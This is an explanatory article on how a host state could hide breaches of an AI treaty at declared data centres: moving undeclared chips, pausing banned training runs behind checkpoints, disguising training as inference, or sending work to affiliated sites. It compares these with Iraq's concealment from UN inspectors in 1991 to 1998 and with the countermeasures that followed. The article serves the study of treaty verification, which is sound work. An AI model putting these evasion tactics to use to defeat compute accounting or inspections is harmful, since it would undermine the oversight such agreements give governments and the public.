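# Concealment at declared AI facilities before inspections

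## What inspectors would check at a declared AI site, and what a host could hide

Concealment at a declared AI facility means hiding a breach of an AI agreement at a data centre that its owner has reported to inspectors. The inspectors don't have to find the building, as they would with a secret data centre, because they already have its address, a right of entry and a list of what should be inside. To hide a breach, the host (the state or operator whose site they inspect) has to make the building match that list for as long as they are looking.

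As of December 2026, no known AI treaty lets inspectors into declared data centres. The agreements reached in 2026 are much more limited. In September the United States and China agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). In November Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions no inspections, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. China Daily reported the signing of an agreement on a global AI organization in July, in *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026), but in September *Near-Term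 Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) still described monitoring AI agreements as a future task. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) did the same on 24 November in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*. They expect that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research, testing and talks with the authorities.

Several proposals do exist. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them; seven include on-site inspectors and six include visits on suspicion. One is a full treaty text with definitions and thresholds, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

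### Declarations and visits

A declaration is the host's own account of what it has and where. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) sketches an AI version of nuclear inspections in which states report the existence, location, technical specifications and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip on their territory, and keep the report up to date. An AI chip is a specialised processor that developers use by the thousand to train or run AI models. The host also declares what each room in a data centre is for. Inspectors can then test specific claims. If a host has declared 20,000 chips and can produce only 19,000, it has to account for the missing 1,000, regardless of what they were used for.

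A routine inspection is a regular visit that needs no prior suspicion. A challenge inspection is a visit that someone demands because they suspect a violation, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. Routine visits can still come with little warning, and Baker wants them to happen at random times and on short notice. There is also a political reason to expect inspectors to rely mainly on routine visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, has long had the right to request special inspections when it suspects a violation. Baker found that it rarely does so, because in practice it needs credible evidence first. An AI inspectorate could plausibly end up in the same position.

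Several proposals would station inspectors at declared sites permanently. Koopmanschap and Barten think violations at these sites are preventable, but their regime would be demanding for a host: inspectors with ongoing access to the chips, tamper-proof cameras, continuous measurement and, as a last resort, shutting the facility down. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates periodic or surprise visits as deployable now, but notes that they are labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Technical substitutes are further off. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computation but could after five years of serious effort. An agreement reached soon would therefore rely on visits, with no inspectors on site between them.

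### What inspectors would compare with the declaration

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) say inspectors at a data centre would look at chip identifiers, activity logs, total computing power, the chip models in use, security measures, records of large training runs, and signs of hardware tampering.

The chip count is the easiest thing to check, because inspectors can work from a random sample. If a site declares N chips and M are missing, an inspector who picks identifiers at random from the declared list and asks to see each chip needs about log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N) picks to find at least one missing with probability p. Baker uses a slightly longer form of this formula. If 1,000 of 20,000 chips are missing, 45 picks give a 90 percent chance of detecting this. If only 100 are missing, it takes about 460. These figures assume that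 the host cannot influence the sample or fetch a missing chip before the inspector reaches the rack.

Inspectors then compare the floor plan with the building, look for rooms the plan leaves out, and check that declared storerooms and offices do not contain working servers.

It is much harder to establish whether the host is using its chips for training or inference. A training run is the long computation that produces or improves an AI model by repeatedly adjusting the numbers that determine its behaviour. The draft by Scher and colleagues counts later fine-tuning as training too. Inference is running a finished model to answer requests. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a training run from which the run can resume. From the aisle, a server doing training looks much like one doing inference. *Near-Term Verification Methods* describes on-site inspection as visually checking which chips are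 there, which does not establish how they are used. Wasil and colleagues think the chips would probably have to keep activity logs for a visit to reveal forbidden training.

That leaves the site's records, which inspectors would check in chip-hours. A chip-hour is one AI chip available for one hour. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes compute accounting, in which the site keeps a register of its jobs, inspectors verify the register, and the site then shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. As a rough example, a site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If declared jobs explain 95 percent of them, 360,000 remain. The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, and Nvidia's H100 chip, at its full rated speed, needs about 281,000 chip-hours to do that many.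 At half that speed, which is closer to real training, it needs about 561,000. One month's leftover chip-hours would then be too few, but two months' would be enough, so a site could explain 95 percent of its chip-hours every month and still have room for a banned run.

### Four tactics

Before an inspection, a host could move undeclared chips out of the building or into a room the inspectors will not enter, much as Iraq emptied sites ahead of United Nations inspectors in the 1990s. It could also bring declared chips back from elsewhere in time for the count. Cameras can record these movements, and inspectors who guard the exits and check whatever leaves an uninspected room have a good chance of interrupting them.

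A host can pause a forbidden training run fairly easily by saving a checkpoint, switching the chips to a permitted workload, and resuming after the inspectors leave. Checking what the machines are running during the visit would not expose the run, but full compute accounting would, because the host would still have to explain the chip-hours used before the visit.

The host could also leave a training run going and declare it as inference. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that users might disguise a workload so that an automated classifier takes it for a permitted one. Training spread over many chips passes far more data between them than text inference does, so heavy traffic between chips is one sign of a disguised run. Inspectors can also have a sample of the declared jobs re-run in a data centre that both sides trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without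 Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes keeping a tamper-evident, timestamped record of all traffic in and out of the site and requiring the host to show later that its declared jobs match the record.

Finally, the host could send the work to an affiliated site, meaning another facility that it or its partners own, control or rent. The declared site might then pass every check without faking anything. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to split training across distant data centres with little loss of efficiency. Most of the traces would then be in the links between sites, the other site's power use, and what employees know. To expose the arrangement, declarations and accounting would have to cover the affiliated sites, and inspectors would have to talk to the staff.

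A host may be hiding something that is present or covering for something that is missing, and inspectors need different checks for each. Extra chips in a back room appear on no list, so inspectors have to search for them instead of sampling from the list. Searching won't find declared chips that have been moved to work elsewhere, so inspectors look for those by working from the list. To pass that check, the host needs a borrowed chip, a forged log entry or an imitation as a stand-in. The case of the American server maker Super Micro concerns dummy servers and the auditors who saw them. One violation can require both kinds of deceit. If chips leave one declared site to work secretly at another, the host has to cover for their absence at the first and hide them at the second. A host that pauses a run has to hide it during the visit and later account for the hours it used.

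### The timing condition

For any of the four tactics to work, the host must finish before the inspectors have secured the rooms, so that nothing can leave and nobody can alter the machines or their logs. Let C be the time the host still needs to finish the concealment once it learns of a visit, N the notice period between the announcement and the inspectors' arrival, and S the time the inspectors then need to secure the rooms. Concealment can succeed only if C < N + S. It may still fail if the host finishes in time but leaves traces.

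Nuclear inspections suggest how much notice a host might get. Baker reports that the IAEA's older safeguards agreements required 24 hours' notice, and that the stricter Additional Protocols cut this to 2 hours, or less in exceptional circumstances. If inspectors took 3 hours to secure a large data centre after arriving (an invented figure), the host's time to hide evidence would fall from 27 hours to 5. Even with no notice, the host would still have 3 hours, so beyond some point, securing the site faster helps more than shortening the notice.

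How much short notice helps depends on how long the host needs to hide the activity, which differs enormously between tactics. Carrying thousands of chips out of a building takes people, vehicles and time, so short notice makes it harder. Pausing a run takes only software commands, and may well be quicker than any notice period a state would accept. A host that has been mislabelling training for months, or has already sent the work to an affiliated site, has almost nothing left to do when the inspection is announced. Short notice therefore mainly guards against moving chips. To detect the other three tactics, inspectors need records from the weeks before the announcement that the host could not have rewritten.

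### Evasion techniques named so far

Wasil and colleagues gave examples of evasion for each of their ten verification methods. For data-centre inspections, they listed concealing unauthorised hardware and doctoring logs. For inspections of AI developers, they listed concealing code or other intellectual property, and finishing the work in an organisation that has not registered as an AI developer. For chip-factory inspections, they listed concealing manufacturing capability. The other methods do not depend on entering a site. They include energy monitoring, which a host could try to defeat by masking a data centre's power use, and chip location tracking, which it could try to spoof.

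The table's entry for concealed hardware covers moving chips. Doctored logs are mostly a supporting step, which a host would need if it paused or relabelled a run and inspectors then asked for the records. The unregistered organisation closely resembles the affiliated site. The table has no entry for pausing a run during a visit. Each entry is a phrase long and gives no estimate of how much time the technique would take or how often it would work, so the table lists concerns without showing that any of the techniques would succeed.

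The paper acknowledged this and called for exercises to test evasion. Working on paper, a red team would devise a way to hide an unauthorised training run or data centre, a blue team would work out which methods would catch it, and the red team would then look for a way round those methods. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) asked for pilot programmes and for red-teaming of the verification technologies themselves. They expected that until this work had made substantial progress, a determined state could probably get round the checks that rely on chips and sensors.

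## Iraq, 1981 to 1998: emptying sites ahead of inspectors

Nobody has yet inspected a data centre under an AI treaty, and Iraq probably offers more evidence than any other country of how a determined host behaves under inspection. From 1991 it hid weapons programmes from two inspectorates. The IAEA covered the nuclear programme, and the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council created after the Gulf War, covered chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. By then Iraq had already practised concealment for years during routine IAEA inspections of a site it had declared.

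### Secret buildings at a declared site

In 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed the Osirak reactor that the French were building at Tuwaitha, Iraq's nuclear research centre south of Baghdad. According to Physics Today, Iraqi officials later said they started a secret programme to enrich uranium because of the raid. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that can sustain a nuclear explosion. Tuwaitha remained the programme's main location, even though the IAEA already visited regularly.

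Inspectors visited only the four locations Iraq had declared at the site: two research reactors, a fuel store and a small fuel-fabrication laboratory. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne 1992) estimates that these took up little more than a quarter of the site. Leslie Thorne had worked in the IAEA's safeguards department and led one of its 1991 teams. An inspector's account from PNNL, an American national laboratory, lists the same four locations among hundreds of buildings. Dimitri Perricos, who led the first team after the war, was surprised to find a whole research area that safeguards inspectors had never entered. In remarks quoted by the Washington Institute, he said Iraq had done most of its clandestine development there.

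Timing also helped Iraq. Before the war, a single IAEA inspector came twice a year, and the agency announced each visit long in advance. Iraq could veto the choice of inspector, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.N. Nuclear Inspection*. The months between visits gave Iraq time to misuse the declared buildings. A list of materials that Iraq gave inspectors in July 1991 confirmed such misuse, according to the IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991). Iraq had secretly made uranium fuel, irradiated it in one of the two reactors the IAEA was inspecting at the time, and extracted six grams of plutonium, far less than the kilograms a bomb takes.

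Iraq kept its large nuclear programme secret for most of a decade. David Kay, who led the second IAEA team in 1991, estimated that 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers were involved, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*. Thorne recalls press speculation about secret work during those years, but no hard information. Iraq didn't need an elaborate disguise for the new research area because inspectors had no right to ask to go inside.

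### The trucks of June 1991

Iraq lost that protection after its defeat in the Gulf War. On 3 April 1991 the Security Council adopted Resolution 687, which obliged Iraq to declare and give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. In May Iraq agreed to let inspectors enter any site without notice.

A high-level committee, whose members included Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz, had already decided to hand over only part of Iraq's arsenal, mainly the least modern part, according to UNSCOM's reconstruction in its final report. The report reached the Security Council with the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999). In April the committee instructed staff at Al Atheer, a plant for developing nuclear weapons, to remove evidence, hide documents, alter the buildings, invent cover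 stories and rehearse with mock inspections. On 18 April Iraq told the IAEA that it had nothing to declare, but nine days later it declared some nuclear materials and facilities.

The first IAEA team reached Tuwaitha in mid-May. Iraqi staff cooperated over the nuclear fuel that the IAEA already knew about, and readily showed inspectors the farmland where they had buried some of it during the bombing. But Thorne describes stripped buildings and burned records in the rest of the site. Somebody had wrecked certain buildings further after the air raids and covered the traces with debris from elsewhere. Jonathan Tucker, a former UNSCOM inspector, adds in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* (1996) that Iraq had razed one test facility at Tuwaitha and covered the ground with dirt.

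Iraq had been testing calutrons there. These machines use giant electromagnets to separate uranium isotopes by weight. The magnets were 4.5 metres across, and many survived. As soon as the first team left Iraq, reconnaissance photographs showed people digging up large discs near Tuwaitha. American analysts could not identify the discs until a human source helped them. The second team, which arrived on 22 June, set out to find the discs.

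Its first target was an army barracks at Abu Ghraib, west of Baghdad. Guards turned the inspectors away on 23 and 25 June and let them in on 26 June, according to a caption in the United Nations' *Field Coverage*. By then the equipment was gone. That evening the American delegate told the Security Council that work crews had been "frantically removing the equipment" while officials barred the team. At one point the inspectors had to step aside to let heavy moving equipment enter. The French delegate said four days had been lost, according to the UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Two Thousand Nine Hundred and Ninety-Fifth Meeting* (1991).

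American satellites followed the trucks to a military transport depot at Falluja. The inspectors arrived unannounced on 28 June, and the guards again refused them entry. During the argument, two members of the team climbed a nearby water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Two others drove to the motorway and caught up with nearly a hundred heavy vehicles. Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. The drivers had left in such a hurry that much of the load was uncovered and several trucks had stalled, and the inspectors photographed the equipment. Rolf Ekeus, who headed UNSCOM, confirmed the refusal and the photographs the same day in *United Nations Report, Friday, June 28* (1991). Some of UNSCOM's later summaries place the photographs at Abu Ghraib, but reports from the time point to Falluja.

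When guards refuse entry, inspectors take longer to secure the rooms, and the host can use that time to finish hiding things. At Abu Ghraib the refusals gave Iraq about three extra days, enough to remove even objects as awkward as calutron magnets. At Falluja Iraq had no notice, but the trucks still got out because the inspectors were stuck at the front and had nobody at the back when the convoy started. Both times, Iraq ignored the chief inspector's order that nothing leave the site.

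Iraq kept the equipment for a few more days but could no longer keep its enrichment programme secret. On 7 July it declared that it had a large programme and nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported.

### Delay, and learning the target in advance

The government officials who escorted every inspection team, whom the inspectors called minders, could block a door with a few guards and very little preparation. The obstruction was impossible to hide, and the Security Council usually heard about it within hours. The host gains time but loses any appearance of cooperation, and how useful that time is depends on what is inside.

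In July 1992 Iraq kept UNSCOM inspectors out of the Agriculture Ministry in Baghdad for 17 days. They had expected to find missile documents there. In March 1996 it kept another team out of the Irrigation Ministry for 18 hours. UNSCOM's deputy chairman, Charles Duelfer, conceded that any incriminating papers had probably not survived the wait. Inspectors found a burning incinerator inside. Iraq's ambassador to the United Nations said, "Every building has some kind of smoke coming out." Papers can be cleared out in an afternoon, much faster than the magnets, which had taken Iraq days.

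Iraq did not always have enough time to empty a site before inspectors arrived. In September 1991 an IAEA team entered two buildings in central Baghdad that housed the nuclear weapon design project. Thorne attributes the find to a security lapse, because staff had left many documents behind. Iraqi soldiers then held the inspectors in the car park for four days and demanded the papers back. They eventually let the team leave with the documents, which included a progress report on the design of an implosion weapon.

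Tucker also lists smaller delays that never amounted to a refusal. Officials who spoke fluent English said they needed an interpreter. At Salman Pak, a biological research site, soldiers put live munitions and a radioactive source in bunkers that inspectors were about to search, and the team had to wait for a specialist. Iraq insisted on 15 hours' notice for helicopter flights so that its air defences could stand down. This seems a reasonable safety precaution, but it also gave Iraq advance warning of visits to remote sites that were meant to be unannounced. Inspectors tried to reveal less by announcing a large block of airspace instead of a destination.

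Iraq's more useful method was to find out in advance where the inspectors were going. Iraqi intelligence bugged their hotel rooms and offices, tapped their telephones and listened to their radios. It also placed agents inside UNSCOM's Baghdad office. One was the interpreter Ekeus took to Jordan in August 1995 to meet General Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons industry and had just fled the country. Kamel recognised the man as his own spy and refused to talk in front of him. A leak of the inspectors' plans gives a site more notice than the inspectors realise. Getting such leaks takes a standing intelligence operation, which Iraq ran for years, but almost no effort on the day of the visit.

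It is harder to tell how much Iraq gained from the spying. According to Tucker, surprise visits found a great deal at first but repeatedly turned up nothing after 1992, partly because of Iraqi surveillance. Some sites looked as though staff had cleared them before the visit. But an empty building could also mean that the tip was wrong or that nothing remained to find, and inspectors had no good way to tell from inside. The evidence about the interpreter is firmer, since his former employer identified him.

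### Moving things between guarded sites

The photographs from Falluja frightened Iraq's leaders. Iraq later admitted that on 30 June 1991 they formed a committee under Tariq Aziz to decide what to do with the weapons and equipment they had kept back. This comes from the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Iraq Concealment* (2008), the text of an UNSCOM briefing to the Security Council. The committee chose to admit the nuclear programme and to destroy many of the other items in secret and, Iraq claimed, without keeping records. Iraq told UNSCOM about the destruction only in March 1992.

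Secret destruction provided good cover for moving equipment. In July 1991 Major Izzadine al-Majid of the Special Republican Guard, the force that protected the regime, took delivery of tools and components for making missile engines. The items were officially on their way to be destroyed, but he hid them at his villa in Abu Ghraib until the guard collected them in March 1992. The operation needed a private house, some trucks and a handful of trusted men. UNSCOM learned of it years later from the major and others who had taken part.

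Iraq then said that the material had come from Al Alam, a dry riverbed near Tikrit, where ten truckloads had gone for demolition. UNSCOM re-examined aerial and satellite images from the first week of July 1991 and counted over 100 vehicles there. The vehicles stayed until 18 July, and the images showed no demolition until 22 July. UNSCOM asked for checkpoint records and vehicle logs, and Iraq said there were none. This may have been true, since UNSCOM's investigators found that convoys under the Special Security Organization, an intelligence service close to the presidency, could pass every checkpoint without papers. Iraq never explained the other 90 or so vehicles, and UNSCOM could not tell from the images what was in them.

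Iraq also removed documents from its weapons sites. In the summer of 1991 a "high authority" ordered the sites' directors to pack their important papers at very short notice. Men from the security services collected the boxes and gave no receipts, according to Iraqi statements in the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995). Until 1995 Iraq maintained that it had destroyed all of these papers.

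Before UNSCOM arrived in 1991, Iraq removed 197 pieces of glass production equipment from its main chemical weapons plant. It then moved them in shipping containers between facilities around Baghdad until 1996, and gave UNSCOM false explanations when asked about them. Moving equipment for five years takes a small, reliable transport unit and a supply of places that inspectors are unlikely to enter, which the security services could provide. But every move also involves vehicles that a camera might catch and drivers who might talk, and UNSCOM relied mostly on old images and witnesses in the cases it managed to reconstruct.

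### Al Hakam, a weapons plant presented as civilian

In 1988 Iraq built Al Hakam, a fermentation plant in the desert about 80 kilometres southwest of Baghdad, to produce biological weapons. It told inspectors that the plant made a bacterial pesticide and a protein supplement for animal feed. Iraq later said it had made about 6,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin there in 1990 and 8,425 litres of anthrax. UNSCOM had not verified these figures when it reported them.

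Iraq could leave the fermenters in place during inspections because it presented the plant as a pesticide factory, which would need them. The managers, the scientists and whoever drafted the declarations had to keep to this story, and did so for more than four years. The plant's poor safety also helped hide its purpose. Many inspectors concluded that nobody could have made anthrax there, since the building had so little protection against leaks that the workers would have been in danger, a risk Iraq had accepted.

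Details that didn't fit the story showed it was false. A spray drier on the pesticide line could produce particles too fine to settle on crops but about the right size to float in the air and reach deep into the lungs. Iraq said ten scientists had worked on its biological programme, all on defensive research, but the people it named were either senior officials or technical staff, with no middle managers. UNSCOM eventually counted more than 150 scientists and senior technicians.

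The most damaging discrepancy was in Iraq's supplies of growth medium, the nutrient in which bacteria multiply. Foreign companies told UNSCOM that Iraq had imported nearly 39 tons of it in 1988 alone, but UNSCOM could account for only 22 tons. Iraq said that the other 17 tons had gone to regional clinics for medical tests and that rioters had then burned the clinics down. But Iraq's hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year for such tests, so the missing medium would have lasted them more than 80 years. It had also come in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms, whereas hospitals normally buy packages of a kilogram or less because opened medium spoils quickly.

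The inspectors' method in Iraq did not depend on catching production in progress. This mattered because, by Iraq's account, production had stopped before the first inspectors arrived. Compute accounting applies the same reasoning to chip-hours.

UNSCOM told the Security Council in April 1995 that Iraq had not accounted for its biological programme. On 1 July Iraq admitted that the programme had been offensive and that Al Hakam had produced warfare agents. Iraq also had political reasons for the admission. It wanted sanctions to end, and Aziz had offered to address the biological question if UNSCOM's next report was favourable enough. The admission came five weeks before Kamel fled, so his defection cannot have prompted it. UNSCOM blew up Al Hakam in June 1996.

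### Declarations that followed the inspectors' knowledge

Iraq had to give UNSCOM a "full, final and complete disclosure" for each type of weapon, but submitted several that were neither complete nor final. According to Tucker, Iraqi officials regularly tried to work out what the inspectors already knew, admitted only that, and presented it as a full account. Over time the declarations came to resemble Western intelligence assessments. UNSCOM began withholding some of its evidence from Iraq to make the next declaration harder to tailor.

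Iraq prepared some of its false figures carefully, making sure that inspectors had something to count. In 1992 it declared that it had destroyed 89 Scud-type missiles the previous summer, but the real number was 83. The six extra missiles hid undeclared tests and Iraq's efforts to build its own missiles. Iraq also showed inspectors the remains of what it said were 45 chemical warheads. They counted 43 nosecones and were broadly satisfied. Iraq later admitted planting about 25 of these nosecones in the excavation area. Only 20 of the warheads had been chemical, and the other 25 belonged to the biological programme, whose existence Iraq was still denying at the time of the count.

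Making a false declaration takes fewer people than moving equipment by convoy, but everyone inspectors might interview has to remember it. It also has to stay consistent with evidence the host may not know about. Iraq said for six years that it had destroyed its missile launchers in July 1991. When UNSCOM checked the images and found no destruction in that month, Iraq changed the date to October.

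Iraq's lie about VX, a nerve agent, took longer to expose. In March 1995 Iraq still claimed that its VX work had been a laboratory project that ran for about a year and a half and failed. Papers that UNSCOM obtained that August showed that Iraq had produced VX on an industrial scale, in a programme lasting more than five years.

### What Kamel's defection revealed

Hussein Kamel was Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and had overseen the weapons programmes for long periods. He left Baghdad on 7 August 1995 and received asylum in Jordan. Less than a week later, the Iraqi government wrote to UNSCOM and the IAEA, saying that Kamel had been hiding important information from them and inviting both back to Baghdad.

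At a meeting on 17 August, Iraq withdrew the biological declaration it had submitted 13 days earlier and admitted that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. On 20 August, as Ekeus and his team prepared to leave for the airfield, an Iraqi general asked him to stop on the way at a farm that had belonged to Kamel. In a locked chicken house there, the team found boxes containing well over half a million pages of documents, along with microfiches, videotapes and some prohibited components. Most of the pages concerned the nuclear programme.

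Ekeus met Kamel in Jordan afterwards and got what the 1995 United Nations note calls useful information. But much of what UNSCOM learned that August came from the Iraqi government, which evidently wanted to disclose it before Kamel did. The disclosure was selective. The farm's manager said that Special Security officers had seized the farm about ten days before the handover, and aerial images showed that someone had removed several shipping containers shortly before UNSCOM arrived. The boxes held nothing from the defence ministry or from the headquarters of the military industries.

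UNSCOM had come close to accepting Iraq's earlier account. In June 1995 it reported that most of the work on missiles and chemical weapons was complete, and it was considering whether to close both files and move to long-term monitoring. After August it had to withdraw earlier favourable findings, most of which it had reached by taking Iraq's declarations at face value. It also found that Iraq had tried to copy missile gyroscopes in 1993 and 1994 using staff and facilities that UNSCOM was monitoring at the time.

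UNMOVIC, which replaced UNSCOM and inspected Iraq in 2002 and 2003, gave a more favourable account in its *Observations and Lessons Learned*. It found that Iraq had halted its secret missile projects once the monitoring system was fully working, and that Kamel and other senior Iraqis had described the inspections as a deterrent. The two accounts are compatible, since UNSCOM had been wrong about Iraq's past for four years but its presence still made it harder for Iraq to start again.

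### UNSCOM investigates the concealment itself

Iraq said that it had stopped concealing things in 1991 and that Kamel had carried on by himself. UNSCOM doubted that one man could have arranged all this. If the organisation that had moved the boxes and provided the trucks still existed, any new declaration might be as false as the old ones. In early 1996, after Iraq resumed its obstruction, UNSCOM decided to target what it called the concealment mechanism, as the Washington Institute recounts.

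UNSCOM began by asking who would have been needed for the concealment. Hiding missile parts required people who understood them, so the military industries had to be involved, and Iraq admitted this. Secret purchases of parts abroad pointed to the foreign intelligence service, which had run front companies in the 1980s. Moving the goods required reliable transport, and images from 1991 showed Special Republican Guard vehicles carrying nuclear equipment while Iraq was hiding it from the IAEA. UNSCOM came to think that the Special Security Organization directed the whole effort. Interviews with participants added detail, even though Iraq had heavily coached many of them.

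UNSCOM next inspected these organisations and watched how they reacted. In June 1996, while guards held inspectors at the gates, an American U-2 reconnaissance plane on loan to UNSCOM photographed vehicles moving at security service sites next to presidential areas. Convoys moved again in direct response to inspections in August and September 1997. Inside the buildings, teams regularly found that files were missing and computers had been purged. UNSCOM admitted that Iraq would ultimately block such visits before inspectors reached anything prohibited, but by this stage it was also interested in the blocking itself. When a host empties a building on short notice, inspectors can learn which building mattered and who does the emptying.

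This evidence had a real weakness, however, because the organisations UNSCOM was inspecting also guarded Saddam Hussein and had every reason to keep foreigners away from their files and vehicles, whether or not they held any weapons. UNSCOM conceded that some of the friction was understandable. Iraq said that the inspectors were gathering intelligence for hostile governments, and UNMOVIC later acknowledged a strong perception that the United States had compromised UNSCOM's independence. A convoy leaving a guard barracks showed that Iraq wanted to keep something from the inspectors, but UNSCOM never established what was on the trucks or what prohibited material Iraq still had by then.

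Better evidence came in March 1998, when inspectors found Iraqi papers from 1993 about removing and safeguarding missile records. The papers contradicted the claim that official concealment had ended in 1991. In its April report to the United Nations (1998), UNSCOM interpreted them as the work of a system rather than one man. By the end of the year, several sources had described to UNSCOM the same structure, in which a small committee under the presidential secretary, Abed Hamid Mahmoud, made the decisions and a dedicated unit moved and guarded the hidden items. The Special Security Organization played a key part in that unit and in tracking the inspectors.

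In July 1998 a team searching the air force headquarters found a record of the chemical munitions Iraq had used in its war with Iran. It listed about 6,000 fewer aerial bombs than Iraq had declared using, so those bombs might never have been dropped. Iraqi officials took the document from the chief inspector's hands, but team members had already written down figures from it. On 5 August Iraq halted all of UNSCOM's disarmament work.

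## Countermeasures against removal and delay, 1991 to 2003

UNSCOM and the IAEA kept changing their methods during the years of obstruction, and the Security Council added to their powers. Some changes cut the notice Iraq got before a visit, or the time it had before inspectors secured the rooms. Others gave inspectors evidence from before the visit, or evidence that Iraq could not reach. Methods that worked fairly well on heavy equipment did little to protect documents.

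### Arriving without notice

United Nations officials sent Iraq proposed rules for no-notice inspections on 6 May 1991. According to Tucker, Iraq rejected them as an infringement of its sovereignty until the Security Council applied heavy pressure, including an implicit threat of force. The rules it accepted eight days later gave it no right to refuse a visit to any site, declared or undeclared. Inspectors could also take photographs, keep documents and install monitoring equipment.

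These rights were of little use if Iraq could guess the destination. Before a surprise visit, a team studied a detailed site map based on aerial photographs. It then took a roundabout route so that its Iraqi minders would not learn the target until the last moment. To counter the bugging and the spies, UNSCOM set up secure areas in Baghdad and New York, gave inspectors radio call signs to use instead of their names, and restricted who could read its reports. Tucker calls these steps modest and says they came late, partly because the United Nations had a culture of sharing information freely. UNMOVIC adds that the inspectors encrypted some of their links to New York and sent the most sensitive material by messenger. They wanted encryption that would keep Iraq out, and accepted that a few more capable states could probably break it.

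Secrecy sometimes led UNSCOM's missile, chemical and biological teams to turn up at the same place at the same time, or to reach a site they thought was new and learn that colleagues inspected it regularly. UNMOVIC put one division in charge of all planning, but its inspectors were in Iraq too briefly to show whether this solved the problem.

Tucker favors short notice mainly because it forces a host to rush, and a host that rushes leaves traces. The half-covered loads and stalled trucks at Falluja fit this argument well. Documents are a harder case, and UNMOVIC doubted that inspections alone could ever be fast or well-targeted enough to stop a host from hiding or destroying them.

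### Guarding the exits

The Falluja convoy had left by a rear exit while the inspectors were arguing at the front. In the surprise visits Tucker describes, inspectors typically ordered workers to stay until the search ended, while helicopters hovered above the perimeter to watch for anything leaving. When guards kept a team out of the Irrigation Ministry in March 1996, the inspectors camped outside and photographed everyone who entered or left.

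Iraq gained less from refusing entry when inspectors were watching the doors. It could still use the delay to destroy things indoors, and the incinerator at the ministry suggests it may have done so, but it would have had trouble getting anything large past the inspectors. On 11 March the same team waited 11 hours outside an underground Republican Guard barracks, where American officials suspected Iraq was hiding missile launchers.

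Guarding the perimeter of a large site takes many people, and inspectors' helicopters can fly only if the host country tolerates them. In June 1996, Iraqi troops aimed anti-aircraft missiles at UNSCOM helicopters over several guard bases.

### Watching from the air

UNSCOM first relied on American satellite photographs, but because their resolution was secret, only the chairman's office and the chief inspectors could see them, and UNSCOM could not keep copies. In September 1991, a U-2 plane lent by the United States began regular flights. Before each flight, UNSCOM told the American government which places it wanted to photograph, and afterwards it received the developed film to keep. Its analysts used the pictures to find undeclared sites, plan visits, and check previously inspected sites for suspicious activity. Crews in three helicopters took closer pictures with hand-held cameras.

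Aerial surveillance was the best countermeasure against Iraq's convoys, though it often proved useful only years later. Even if Iraq changed the date on which it said it had destroyed its missile launchers, inspectors could check the new date against aerial photographs kept in New York.

The pictures were much less useful for identifying objects. In July 1991 the United States told UNSCOM that satellite pictures showed undeclared Scud missiles at an Iraqi base. A team went there within 48 hours and found decoys.

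By 2002 inspectors depended less on one government for aerial and satellite images. UNMOVIC bought commercial satellite images that showed details as small as 60 centimetres. It also had U-2 and Mirage flights, was trying out German drones, and hired a helicopter that could take pictures at night.

### Cameras, tags and sensors

Between visits, UNSCOM relied on instruments it left behind. Its Baghdad centre watched dozens of factories by closed-circuit video, mostly plants that did legitimate work but could also make weapons or weapon parts. UNMOVIC's review reports that sunlight blinded some cameras at certain hours, dust covered the lenses, power cuts left rooms dark at night, and heat interrupted the signal from some locations. Reviewing the recordings also took much staff time.

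Iraq often stopped using equipment once inspectors pointed a camera at it. This was a partial success, since the machine was out of service, but inspectors learned nothing about machines elsewhere. Cameras that filmed vehicles entering and leaving a site gave a rough idea of how busy it was. Sometimes they also showed whether Iraq was preparing for an inspection before the team arrived, which could reveal that somebody had leaked the plan. UNMOVIC found cameras more useful at missile sites than at biological ones.

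Ekeus warned that a chemical plant could make warfare agents for a month or two and then go back to permitted work, a problem that resembles a paused training run. A camera would show that the plant was running, but probably not what was in the pipes.

Inspectors also tagged missile hardware so that they could recognise it on the next visit, and restricted Iraq's reuse of parts from the short-range missiles it could legally keep. Chemical detectors were less reliable as evidence because most of their alarms did not come from a warfare agent. Disabling equipment was not always permanent. UNSCOM had Iraq cut a V-shaped piece out of a bowl for mixing missile propellant, but Iraq later welded in a new piece, which made the bowl usable again.

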